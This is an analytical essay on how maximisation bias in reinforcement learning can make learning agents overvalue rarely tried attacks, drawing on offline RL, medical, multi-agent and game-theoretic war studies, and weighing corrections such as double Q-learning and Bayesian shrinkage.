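*Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) traces how an error in one value estimate spreads to earlier ones. To update the value of a recorded action, the learner needs a value for the situation that followed. Its current policy may choose an action there that nobody took, so the network estimates that action's value by generalising from other data. In the paper's equation, the error in the earlier value is the discount factor times the error in the later value, plus an error from differences between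 the record and the real environment and between the learned policy and the best one. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error that arises 50 steps later therefore still reaches the earlier value at about 60% of its size. Because the record is fixed, the learner can't try the unfamiliar action and see the result, as an agent that could act would eventually do.

The errors become positive because the policy favours actions with high estimates. The equation alone doesn't imply this. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) reports an experiment that separates this selection effect from the effect of unfamiliarity, which made the errors larger. The experimenters tracked 1,000 recorded pairs of situation and action while training a policy to control a simulated running robot. To estimate the true value for each saved version of the policy, they ran the simulation three times from each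 situation. The value function used to optimise the policy gave estimates that were too high. Value functions trained from scratch on independent data didn't have this bias, although their squared error tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behaviour.

How much a record contains about attacks depends on who made it. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), a paper on AI control of data centres, notes that records of routine operation cover only a small range of actions. A record of mostly peaceful dealings probably has the same gap. The few attacks in it may also be unrepresentative. If commanders attacked only when they had good intelligence, and the record omits that intelligence, attacking will look better than it is. That error doesn't come from maximisation, and a longer record of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

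Research on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, offers an analogy, with rarely given treatments in place of rarely tried attacks. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that the estimated values of such treatments are extrapolations, and that maximisation favours "precisely the treatments the records cannot verify".

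Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) reported an example in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients to train an algorithm to choose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. The records had no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm selected that option because it had no recorded bad results.

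The estimated benefits were also impossibly high. With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, discounted over an average stay, the doctors' decisions were worth about 30, and saving every patient would have been worth about 50. The learned policy's estimated value, from a model built from the records, was about 70.

The rare action here was the mild one, so the analogy supports the claim about scarce data but not the claim about aggression. Scarcity may not fully explain the bias. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) found a similar bias against aggressive treatment and attributed it to confounding, because sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often.

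Checking a policy against the same records may not expose the error. One common method gives most weight to the recorded cases that match what the policy would have done. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that a policy of never treating critical patients could score very well under this method. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so nearly all the deaths would drop out of the calculation.

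### Attacks that can't be repeated

Some attacks can happen only once, because they destroy the rival, the agent or the relationship between them. The result may still correct the estimate, but too late for the agent to use it, so only other agents with access to the result could benefit. Suppose the agent in the running example had practised its four attacks in a simulator and then had one real opportunity. It would attack in 5 cases out of 16, expecting 6.8 on average and getting 2.

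An irreversible attack also gives a temporary error more chances to do harm. Suppose the agent estimates the value of attacking afresh every day, and on any given day there is a 1% chance that the estimate is high enough to make it attack. If the daily errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at some point in 100 days is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%$$

If the agent could abandon the attack the next morning, it would lose only one day to a bad estimate. Because it can't, whether it attacks depends on the highest of the hundred estimates. This is the same selection effect as before, across days instead of actions. But if the error is the same every day, waiting doesn't raise the chance of a mistaken attack above the original 1%.

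### Opponents that keep changing

When an opponent changes its behaviour, old results mislead the agent no matter how many it has. Suppose the agent wins 75% of its attacks, which makes attacking worth 6. If the opponent then improves until the agent wins only half of them, the value of attacking drops to 2, while negotiating is still worth 3.

If every attack now gave the average result, a learner with a step size of 0.1 would need 14 attacks to bring its estimate below 3. With a step size of 0.01, it would need 138. A learner that used a plain average and had already made 100 attacks would need about 300 more.

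Each overestimate is temporary, but a new one forms whenever the opponent improves. When the opponent gets weaker, the agent underestimates attacks instead, and that error can last much longer because of the hot stove effect. Both errors can occur even if attacks were neither rare nor erratic at first.

A larger step size lets a learner follow its opponent more closely, but keeps its estimates noisy. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed in 2015 that errors caused by a changing environment can push the highest estimate upwards, just as random payoffs do. Besides tuning the step size, Wagenbach and Sabatelli used a moving average of rewards in the update to reduce overestimation. However, a moving average would make the learner slower to notice when its opponent changes.

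Ackermann, Osa and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics*, show that reacting slowly can hurt a team facing an adversary that learns. In one of their games, a team had to send messages that an adversary was learning to decode. The adversary became better at decoding when the learners updated their policies less often, which gave the value estimates more time to settle. Less frequent updates did improve the results in a cooperative navigation game.

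### What replaces the sample count in a neural network

A neural network can produce an informative estimate of an attack's value even if the agent has never tried that attack. The estimate's reliability depends on *coverage*, which is how well the data represent similar situations and actions.

In linear regression this has an exact form. Suppose the agent describes each attack by a number z, its strength relative to the rival's, and fits a straight line to the payoffs. Choose the scale so that the n recorded attacks have an average z of 0 and a variance of 1. If the true relationship is a straight line and the payoff variance is s² everywhere, the variance of the estimate at strength z is

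$$\frac{s^2}{n}\,(1+z^2)$$

With n recorded attacks, the agent's estimate for an attack at z is as reliable as a plain average of n/(1 + z²) tries of that exact attack. For n = 100, this effective sample count is 100 at z = 0, 50 at z = 1 and about 4 at z = 5. So even if the agent has never made an attack at z = 5, its estimate for that attack is about as reliable as an average of four tries.

The agent's errors in valuing unfamiliar attacks come from its experience with familiar ones. With a payoff standard deviation of 5, the slope of the line is typically wrong by about 0.5. If the slope is too steep by that amount, the agent overvalues an attack at z = 5 by 2.5 and one at z = 6 by 3, even if it has tried neither. Any error in the line's height is separate.

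Earlier, an agent with ten untested targets, each as good to attack as negotiating would be, almost never negotiated when the errors in its ten estimates were independent. If all ten estimates share one error, the agent overvalues either every attack or none, and it negotiates about half the time.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of coverage with simulated regressions, in which more observations brought the fitted line closer to the true one and narrowed its uncertainty band. They conclude that unfamiliar actions are the most likely to introduce large errors into the updates. The formula above doesn't apply directly to a neural network, so they measure a network's uncertainty by how much two separately trained value functions disagree. Two networks can agree and both be wrong, for example if they learned from the same unrepresentative attacks.

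A larger network doesn't make up for missing data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound on how much an agent loses on a new task. The bound depends on the agent's error on its training tasks and on how well those tasks cover the new one, and a larger model reduces only the training error. The proof assumes that a policy's value changes smoothly from one task to the next, which the paper says may not hold if the task's structure changes abruptly. The outbreak of a war could well be such a change.

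Attacks share errors when the network represents them similarly. In *QSIM*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents in combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft. They trained an encoder to represent each action by its effect on what the agents observe next. For one type of unit, the encoder placed attacks on different enemies close together and well away from movements. If a value network grouped actions in the same way, one lucky attack would raise its estimates for all the attacks.

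Evidence also suggests that value functions that share parts of a network share errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained pairs of value functions and used each to check the other's estimates. Pairs that shared most of their layers usually overestimated the most, while pairs in completely separate networks often underestimated.

Uneven coverage can do more harm than a large error that is the same everywhere. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) show this in *Generalization in offline RL* with a simulated robot arm. They trained networks on deliberately low values for four arm positions, then tested them in other positions. When they lowered the values equally in equivalent positions, the networks still acted almost optimally, even with errors ten times the highest possible return. When they lowered them unequally, performance got worse as the errors grew.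 They note that when an agent learns from fixed data, coverage determines where such distortions fall. If the data contains attacks on one neighbour and none on a very similar one, the agent may learn to treat the two differently for no good reason.

### Measured overestimates in single agents

Researchers measure overestimation in a trained agent by comparing the values it predicts with the returns it then gets. Nagarajan and colleagues did this for Double DQN on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Van Hasselt and colleagues had designed this version of DQN to overestimate less, but it still overestimated in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*. The measurement covers only the actions the agent took in its evaluation episodes.

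Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the error on a real robot arm in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. A person watched the arm and took over when it went wrong. In episodes that ended in success after a takeover, the researchers examined the stretches where the arm had stopped making progress before the person stepped in. The table gives their results for HIL-SERL, the existing method they wanted to improve on.

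| Task | Predicted value minus realised return | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | +0.029 | 85% |
| Inserting a block | +0.114 | 73% |
| Picking up an object | +0.019 | 67% |
| Picking up and placing an object | +0.054 | 55% |
| Moving a part between pegs | +0.060 | 10% |

The error is positive in all five tasks but has no clear relation to the success rate. If success earns a reward of 1, as is usual, the errors are between 2% and 11% of the largest possible return. They would probably be larger if the comparison included failed episodes, or if nobody had rescued the arm, because the realised returns would then be lower.

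Maximisation may not be the main cause of the overestimate, because the method Liu and colleagues discuss already counteracts maximisation bias by using the lower of two value estimates in its updates. They attribute the overestimate to the way the method assigns credit. The reward for success flows back through the whole episode, including the mistakes that a person had to repair. The same could happen to an agent whose reckless attacks succeed because an ally steps in. Such an agent would learn a high value for attacking even if it had attacked many times.

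### Measured overestimates in groups of agents

Ackermann and colleagues made an early measurement of overestimation with several agents, using MADDPG, a method in which each agent has a value network that sees every agent's actions during training. Each agent also trains a second network to produce actions that its value network rates highly, which favours overvalued actions just as taking an explicit maximum over a list of actions would.

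In a cooperative navigation task, the researchers took situations and actions from the agents' recent experience, ran 200 simulations of 100 steps from them, and compared the average discounted reward with the predicted value. Over five training runs, MADDPG tended to overestimate the value, especially early in training. The runs with overestimation ended with significantly worse performance than the runs without it.

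They add that underestimates spread less than overestimates, because agents choose undervalued actions less often.

Overestimation peaked early in MADDPG, but in other methods it can keep growing with further training. In *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested QMIX, which combines the agents' individual values into one value for the team. Their tasks included predators chasing prey and a noisy version of the StarCraft scenarios. QMIX's estimates rose rapidly, and where the researchers compared these with true returns, the gap widened as training continued.

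Part of the reason is in how QMIX combines the values. Let wᵢ be the amount by which the team's value rises when agent i's value rises by 1. Yang and colleagues show that if the target is too high by Δy, one update with step size α raises the team's value by approximately

$$2\alpha\,\Delta y\sum_i w_i^2$$

Larger weights make the same error grow faster. On the task with the worst overestimation, QMIX's weights were orders of magnitude larger than those of Yang and colleagues' corrected method.

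Li and colleagues also found that QMIX accumulates a positive error on several StarCraft maps. They add a theoretical limit for teams of different sizes. If each of N agents has |A| actions, the team has |A|^N joint actions. If the errors in their values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the maximization bias is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2N\ln|A|}$$

The limit grows with the square root of the number of agents. If each agent has ten actions, the limit is 2.1σ for one agent, 4.8σ for five and 9.6σ for twenty.

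This is only an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that larger teams overestimate more. Its main assumption, that the errors are independent, doesn't hold for QMIX, because QMIX calculates the values of all joint actions from a few individual ones. Yang and colleagues cite a different result for such methods, in which the bias is proportional to N.

The two results agree in a simple case. Suppose the team's value is the sum of N individual values with equally noisy, independent errors, and each agent has ten equally good actions. Each agent's highest estimate is then too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and the team's bias is N times that. But the standard deviation of the team's value is only √N times that of an individual value, so the bias measured in team standard deviations grows with √N.

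Ackermann and colleagues found no significant difference in overestimation between team sizes in their experiments. However, they measured overestimation relative to the true values. If those values also grow with team size, the absolute error could grow without changing the ratio.

In all these team experiments, the learners shared a goal with their teammates, and in StarCraft they fought a scripted enemy. Attacking is routine there, so the results give no information about attacks that agents rarely try.

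### The missing measurement

None of these studies breaks the error down by type of action, payoff variance or visit count, and no other study appears to do so for attacks or defections. The closest is *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026), which varies the number of actions and the standard deviation of the rewards in a small test problem. It reports the highest estimate in one situation, so its results don't show whether the noisier or rarer actions are responsible for the overestimate.

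A direct test would compare predicted and realised values for attacks and peaceful actions, grouped by how often the agent had tried each. It would need to include both actions the agent chooses and actions the experimenter forces on it, because chosen actions alone can't show whether the agent overvalues rare actions in general or only the ones it picks.

The experimenter would save a set of situations from a trained agent's games and record its estimate for every available action. They would then simulate each action many times from each situation, with the agent following its usual policy afterwards and the opponent's policy frozen. The difference between the estimate and the average return is the error for that action, and the spread of the returns gives the payoff variance. If the returns have a standard deviation of 5, 400 simulations bring the standard error down to 0.25.

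An agent that chooses its own actions tries an action more often after good luck, so its visit counts depend partly on luck. The experimenter could remove this effect by training some agents on fixed schedules, with attacks in 1%, 10% or 50% of rounds, and comparing them with agents that choose freely. If the agents use a network, the experimenter would have to replace plain visit counts with effective sample counts, or could start with games small enough for a table to store the values.

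The examples worked out earlier show how the results could tell the explanations apart:

| How the agent learned the value of attacking | Average error when the agent chooses to attack | Average error when the experimenter forces an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacks on a fixed schedule | +1.99 | 0 |
| Four attacks, then 96 more after a good start or none after a bad one | +0.42 | −0.96 |
| Four attacks, each followed by a choice among ten noisy options, with bootstrapping | above +2.5 | about +2.5 |

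Chosen attacks would show a positive error in all three cases, so distinguishing between the cases requires the forced attacks. For forced attacks, an average error near zero would point to selection at the moment of choice, a negative one to the hot stove effect, and a positive one to an error that bootstrapping had stored. To support the argument about conflict, the error would also have to be larger for chosen attacks than for chosen peaceful actions, and to grow as the number of tries falls.

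## From an overestimated attack to conflict between learners

Even if such a test found a large error for attacks, the error would cause conflict only where it changed an agent's choice. It did so in about 21% of training runs in the earlier example where attacking was worth 2 less than negotiating and the agent had tried attacking four times.

Suppose two such agents meet with frozen policies, and either can start a fight alone. If their errors are independent, both stay peaceful with probability 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.62, so at least one attacks with probability 0.38. The probability of at least one attacker rises to 0.69 in a group of five agents and 0.91 in a group of ten. If a fight required both sides to agree, two agents would fight with probability 0.04.

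The errors may not be independent. Two copies of one trained agent make the same mistake, but two agents that learned by fighting each other may make opposite mistakes, because each fight that one won by luck was a loss for the other.

| How the two agents' errors are related | At least one wrongly attacks | Both wrongly attack |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 21% | 21% |
| Independent | 38% | 4% |
| Opposite | 42% | 0% |

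Negotiation can prevent some of these fights, since an agent that overvalues attacking might accept a larger share of whatever is in dispute. Let the prize be worth 1 in total. Agent 1 wins a fight with probability p, and fighting costs the agents c₁ and c₂. A fight is then truly worth p − c₁ to agent 1 and 1 − p − c₂ to agent 2. If their estimates contain errors e₁ and e₂, no division of the prize satisfies both when

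$$e_1+e_2 \;>\; c_1+c_2$$

So one agent's overestimate can rule out a settlement even if the other agent's estimate is exact. Suppose p is one half, each cost is 0.1, and each agent estimates its chance of winning from four earlier fights against other opponents. No division satisfies both agents if they have won at least five of those eight fights in total, which happens in 36% of cases. With 100 earlier fights each, no division satisfies both in about 0.2% of cases. If the agents had instead fought each other in the four earlier fights, their estimates would always add up to 1, so an acceptable division would always exist.

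### The same selection with a different source of error

Economists have studied a similar overestimate in agents that reason rationally from different starting beliefs, or *priors*. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, shows that an agent trying to pick the action most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances it has overestimated than one whose chances it has underestimated.

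For example, suppose two rival generals each have three battle plans, and every plan's true chance of success is 50%. Each general overestimates or underestimates each plan's chance by 10 percentage points, with equal probability. A general who picks the most promising plan expects a 60% chance of success in seven cases out of eight, and 57.5% on average. The two generals' expectations then add up to 115% on average, although only one can win. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), Van den Steen describes a related effect in which two agents' estimates of their own contributions often add up to more than 100%.

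The selection is the same as in maximization bias, but the source of the error is different. An agent's estimate from four attacks is noisy because the sample is small, and more attacks would correct it. Van den Steen's agents can disagree even when they have seen the same evidence. They also tend to credit success to their own choice and blame failure on outside factors, and Van den Steen argues in the working paper that these biases hinder learning. A Q-learner, by contrast, lowers its estimate by the usual amount after a lost fight, whatever caused the loss.

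*Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents* finds that agents with differing priors give too much weight to information whose precision they overestimate. They therefore become too sure of their final estimates, and this overconfidence tends to grow as data accumulate. But this is an error about how reliable an estimate is, which a learner that stores only averages doesn't track.

People make the simpler mistake too. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, reports four studies with students and managers. In one, described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants looked at details of recently sold houses, chose the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. Their estimates were significantly too high compared with those of people who judged a single house assigned at random. In a second experiment, participants overestimated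 the houses they later chose even before choosing them, so they weren't just justifying a decision.

Other experiments used job candidates' scores and the money in jars. According to a summary in Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants generally judged single options without bias but significantly overestimated the best-looking option in a set. The overestimate grew when the true values were closer together or more uncertain, and when there were more options. In Smith and Winkler's calculations, the expected disappointment is large under these same conditions.

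Feiler advises picking the option that looks best and then lowering one's expectations of it. That works if all the options are about equally uncertain. It would not stop a mistaken attack, because the agent would lower its estimate only after choosing. The agent would have to shrink the noisier estimate before choosing, as Smith and Winkler recommend. The experiments don't test this, since their summaries include no comparison between noisy and reliable options. The house and jar tasks also involved no opponents.

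### What an opponent's willingness to fight reveals

Many political scientists have argued that wars begin because of *mutual optimism*, when both sides expect to do better by fighting than by settling. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that a rational leader would notice that the opponent is also willing to fight, and would take this as a bad sign about their own chances.

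They illustrate the objection with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 and the other loses 1, and both pay a small cost. If either refuses, both get 0. A naive player assumes the opponent's number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, so agrees to play with a 4, 5 or 6.

But if Bob plays only with a 4 or higher, Alice can at best tie with a 4, so she should refuse. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s in play. A 5 can then at best tie, so both players also refuse to play with a 5. With only 6s left, every game is a tie that costs both players money, so neither ever agrees to play.

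The general proof is short. Let W be the set of circumstances in which the two countries go to war, and let rᵢ be country i's share in a settlement. If both must agree to fight, each must expect at least as much from war as from settling, on average over W:

$$E[p_1-c_1\mid W]\ge E[r_1\mid W],\qquad E[p_2-c_2\mid W]\ge E[r_2\mid W]$$

The two chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the two shares. Adding the inequalities gives 1 − E[c₁ + c₂ | W] ≥ 1, which is impossible because war is costly. So the countries never fight in equilibrium.

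The theorem assumes that either side can insist on a settlement, that both know when a war is about to happen, and that they start from the same prior. It also holds for some leaders who aren't fully rational, such as those who ignore bad news. But Fey and Ramsay note that war may become possible if the priors differ, so Van den Steen's agents could still fight. Agents that treat noisy averages as the truth could too, because if two of them each overvalue fighting, neither takes the other's willingness to fight as a reason to doubt its own estimate.

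### What a learner infers from its own payoffs

If a learner averages its own payoffs against opponents that can refuse to fight, its data reflect their choices, even though it doesn't reason about why they agreed. Suppose a learner keeps a separate average for each of its own die rolls, and its opponent plays only with a 4 or higher. When the learner plays with a 4, it ties one game in three and loses the other two, so it loses 0.67 per game on average, plus the cost. It soon stops playing with a 4.

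If the opponent learns the same thing, a 5 becomes a losing roll too, and only 6s remain. Two learners can therefore reach the same answer that two strategic players would reach without playing, but they have to lose games first. The last step can also be slow, because an agent that averages all its results still counts the games it won with a 6 against weaker rolls.

Exploration can prevent the last step. Suppose the opponent prefers to play only with a 6 but picks an action at random 10% of the time. It then plays with each lower roll 5% of the time and with a 6 95% of the time. In the games that take place, a learner with a 6 faces a lower roll, and wins, in about one game out of five. This is worth 0.21 per game before the cost. The cost is less than 1/6 in Fey and Ramsay's example, so the learner is right to keep playing with a 6.

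The outcome is different if the learner trained against opponents that couldn't refuse. It would correctly learn that a 4, 5 or 6 is worth 1/6, 3/6 or 5/6 against a random roll, before the cost. Suppose two such learners then meet with their policies frozen, and either can refuse. They play whenever both have at least a 4, which happens a quarter of the time. Before the cost, each learner's value estimates average 0.5 in these games, but by symmetry its average gain is 0.

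No amount of this training would remove that error, because the estimates are exact for the opponents in training. The opponent now chooses which fights take place, and the learner has no experience of that selection. An agent that practised its attacks on unwilling victims could likewise overestimate its chances against rivals that choose to fight, even after thousands of attacks. If it had made only a few attacks, maximization bias would add to this error.

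### When either side can start the fight

Most attacks don't need the victim's consent. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, Fey and Ramsay (2019) study countries that can each start a war alone. They prove that if even one country might receive private information that makes war look better than settling, every pure-strategy equilibrium has some chance of war. In any pure-strategy equilibrium where wars occur, at least some of them begin without mutual optimism.

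An earlier version of this argument, in Fey and Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), uses the example of an office shared by two students. If the light is sometimes on when only one student is in, it can't be explained by both being there. The same reasoning applies to overestimated attacks, since one agent's error is enough to start a conflict.

Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, defend the older view. They argue that Fey and Ramsay's original criticism neglects how beliefs lead to war, and they propose two mechanisms, costly signalling and a trade-off between risk and return. In the trade-off, a country makes a high demand that a weak rival would accept but a strong one would reject. Fey and Ramsay reply that Slantchev and Tarar's model can't describe optimism on both sides because only one country in it has private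 information.

For a learner, this dispute over definitions matters less than how overestimation arises. A high demand brings a high reward when the rival accepts and a low one when it leads to war. A learner that has made only a few such demands could overvalue them, just as it could overvalue attacks.

When either country can start a war alone, thinking about the opponent's choice can also make war more likely. In one of Fey and Ramsay's examples from 2019, each country is equally likely to be type A, B or C. Types A and B beat type C with probability 0.65, and all other fights are even. Peace gives each country a payoff of 0.5, and war gives it its probability of winning minus a loss of between 0.05 and 0.15. Before considering what its opponent will do, every type expects to do worse in war than in peace. One equilibrium is peaceful, but in another, types A and B always attack, so war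 occurs in eight out of nine cases. They attack because an opponent that doesn't attack must be type C, and they do better fighting type C than staying at peace.

One agent's mistakes can therefore give another agent a good reason to attack. Start from the peaceful equilibrium and let types A and B of one country attack by mistake with probability x, while type C never does. A type A or B opponent gains by attacking when

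$$0.15-c \;>\; 2c(1-x)$$

where c is the cost of war. If the cost is 0.10, x must exceed 75%, so an error rate of 21% would change nothing. If the cost is 0.06, x must exceed only 25%. A learner that averaged its payoffs accurately against such opponents would start attacking too, without overestimating anything.

Whether mistakes spread in this way depends on the game. In the Stag Hunt, a partner that defects too often makes defection the better choice for the other player. In Chicken, a driver who overestimates the value of going straight and keeps doing it teaches the other to swerve, which makes going straight the better choice and the high estimate correct.

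### Overconfident states that outlast the others

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, simulated 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces to test whether agents that attack too often lose out to better-informed rivals. Each state multiplied its own strength by a fixed confidence factor when deciding whether to attack. The factor was above 1 for overconfident states and below 1 for underconfident ones, with a median of 1 at the start. A state attacked the neighbour it was most likely to beat, if it put its chances above 50%. Actual strength decided the outcome, and the winner took one province from the loser.

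Overconfident states usually took over. Johnson and colleagues repeated the simulation with 162 combinations of settings, such as grid size and number of states. The survivors' median confidence ended above 1 in every combination and averaged 1.6. However, states with extremely high confidence did badly.

Part of the explanation is what Johnson and colleagues call the lottery effect. Suppose a bold state fights ten even battles for one province each, while a cautious one fights two. Neither gains anything on average, but the bold state has a 17% chance of gaining at least four provinces, while the cautious one can gain at most two. The bold state is equally likely to lose at least four, and in the simulation many overconfident states did die. The survivors came disproportionately from the lucky ones, whose early gains gave them more resources for later wars. Overconfident states also joined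 attacks on weak neighbours more often, which forced the victims to divide their defences.

The simulation shows that overestimating attack need not be a handicap in a contest for survival. It doesn't show that the typical overconfident state does well, and the result depends on several assumptions:

- Fighting costs nothing by default, apart from the province that the loser gives up. The advantage of overconfidence shrinks as Johnson and colleagues add costs.
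- States can gang up on a victim but can't form defensive alliances.
- An unbiased state attacks only when the odds favour it. If states attacked at lower odds, underconfidence would do better. If they demanded higher odds, overconfidence would do better still.
- Every state sees its rivals' true strength, so overconfidence gains nothing by bluffing.

The states also never learn. Johnson and colleagues argue that learning would only speed up the result, because states would copy their most successful rivals. But a state that learned from its own battles would find that it won fewer than it expected, and could lower its confidence. The simulated states are closer to agents with frozen policies, and their overconfidence is a fixed trait, not the result of having tried few attacks. Still, the simulation suggests how such an error could persist among learners. If a developer trained many agents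 and kept the one with the most territory, that agent could be a lucky one that overvalued attacking.

### A test with double Q-learning

If overestimation makes learners less cooperative, reducing it should make them more cooperative. *Reputation in public goods cooperation under double Q-learning protocol* appears to offer a test of this. It compares ordinary Q-learning with double Q-learning among 40,000 players on a grid. Each player belongs to five overlapping groups, and the game multiplies each group's contributions and divides the total equally among the group's members. Contributing raises a player's reputation, which can count towards that player's reward.

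When reputations could change, double Q-learning led to clearly more cooperation if the game multiplied contributions by less than 3. With higher multipliers, the difference was negligible. When reputations were fixed, some groups of ordinary Q-learners cooperated slightly more than the corresponding groups of double Q-learners. The paper discounts this result because fixed reputations are unrealistic, but a general effect of overestimation on cooperation should not depend on whether reputations can change.

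The two learners also differ in more than their bias. A double Q-learner has two tables of values and updates only one per round, so each table gets about half as many updates. When it acts, it follows the table with the higher value, which adds a choice of the highest estimate that the ordinary learner doesn't make. Either difference could affect how often players cooperate. The paper never compares the learned values with the rewards players later received, so it can't show how much either method overestimated, or whether the error was larger for free-riding.

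In any case, the study's step size of 0.8 makes it a poor test of the claim about rare actions. By the formula for constant step sizes, the noise from independent payoffs reaches 96% of its final variance after a single try, so the estimate for an action tried once is about as noisy as for one tried a thousand times.

A cleaner comparison would give both kinds of learner two tables, the same rule for choosing actions and the same number of updates. They would differ only in whether they use the same table to pick the best next action and to estimate its value. If the double learners still cooperated more, and the ordinary learners had overvalued free-riding more than contributing, overestimation would be the likely cause.

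## What the standard corrections do to rarely tried actions

Double Q-learning is the best known of several corrections for overestimation. Researchers usually judge these methods by their average error or final score, but the argument about conflict depends on how each method affects the estimated value of a single noisy action that the agent has rarely tried.

The test case is the earlier agent, which has negotiated 100 times and attacked four times. Payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 for negotiating and 5 for attacking, so the variances of the agent's value estimates are 0.01 and 6.25. If attacking is worth 2 less than negotiating, the agent wrongly prefers to attack 21% of the time.

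### Choosing with one set of data and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's method keeps two tables of action values, A and B, and updates one of them at random after each step. To update A, the learner finds the best next action according to A but takes that action's value from B:

$$Q^A(s,a) \leftarrow Q^A(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q^B(s',a^*) - Q^A(s,a)\right], \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a'} Q^A(s',a')$$

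To update B, Double Q-learning swaps the roles of the two tables. Each result updates only one table, so the luck that made an action look best in A doesn't raise its value in B.

The method rests on a lemma about the double estimator. Suppose A and B hold independent, unbiased estimates, and a* is the action with the highest estimate in A. Then

$$E\left[\hat q^B_{a^*}\right] \;=\; E\left[q_{a^*}\right] \;\le\; \max_a q_a$$

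The equality holds because B's errors are independent of A's choice, so they average zero. The inequality holds because no action is worth more than the best one. The two sides are equal only if A always picks an action that is truly best.

The shortfall is the regret from choosing with A alone, which has only half the data. In the test case, A contains two attacks and 50 negotiations, so choosing with A picks the worse action 29% of the time. An earlier action that leads to this choice is therefore undervalued by 0.57, whereas ordinary Q-learning would overvalue it by 0.30. Berman and colleagues describe the same trade-off in product tests, where splitting the data removes the bias but raises the regret.

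Double Q-learning works best when the later options are about equally good. In the earlier example, where each attack led to ten unfamiliar options of equal value, Q-learning valued attacking at about 4.5 instead of 2. If each table is updated from two of the four attacks, double Q-learning values attacking at exactly 2 on average, and the agent seldom prefers it.

But the method changes nothing when the agent chooses an action. Van Hasselt's learner usually takes the action with the highest average across its two tables. If each table has half the results, this average is the same as the plain average of all the results. The agent in the test case still wrongly attacks 21% of the time, and it still overestimates the attack's value when it does.

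Double Q-learning can also underestimate by more than the lemma suggests. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* compared it with Q-learning in a problem with one situation and between 20 and 80 equally good actions. As the number of actions grew, Q-learning's estimates rose further above the true value and double Q-learning's fell further below it. Under the lemma, double Q-learning should have no error when all actions are equally good, so the negative error must have another source. One possible source is the learner's ε-greedy exploration, since adaptive sampling pushes averages down.

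The usual version of the method for neural networks is Double DQN, which trains only one network and takes the value of the chosen action from an older copy of it. The copy shares many of the network's errors, which helps explain the overestimation that Nagarajan and colleagues measured. They also trained agents with two value functions that learned from each other, and these scored better than Double DQN overall. The version whose two functions shared layers had the best median score, even though the version with two separate networks overestimated much less.

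### Shrinking the noisier estimate

Bayesian shrinkage, the remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed, can change which action the agent chooses. Suppose that before seeing any results, the agent expects an action's value to come from a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². If its estimate q̂ has estimator variance v, the corrected estimate is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v}\,(\hat q - m)$$

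With a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, an estimate of 3 becomes 3/7.25, or about 0.41, for attacking and 3/1.01, or about 2.97, for negotiating. The correction is therefore largest where the selection error is largest. *SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to changes in a language model's prompts that were adopted because they scored well in tests.

If the prior is right, the action with the highest corrected estimate is, on average, worth as much as estimated. This is because each corrected estimate is the average true value of all actions with the same record, and the agent uses only that record to choose.

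If the prior is wrong, shrinkage can make the agent more aggressive. In the table, attacking is always worth 2 less than negotiating, and the agent uses the prior above for both actions.

| True value of negotiating | True value of attacking | Chance of attacking, no shrinkage | Chance of attacking, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 21% | 0.1% |
| 0 | −2 | 21% | 22% |
| −1 | −3 | 21% | 95% |

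In the last row, the agent accurately estimates the value of negotiating at about −1. It has little data on attacking, so its estimate for attacking stays close to the prior mean of 0, which is higher. Preferring to attack would be sensible if the prior were right, because a true value of −3 would then be very rare. But a developer who set the prior from ordinary situations could produce an agent that attacks whenever its peaceful options are unusually bad. A separate, lower prior mean for attacks would reduce this risk.

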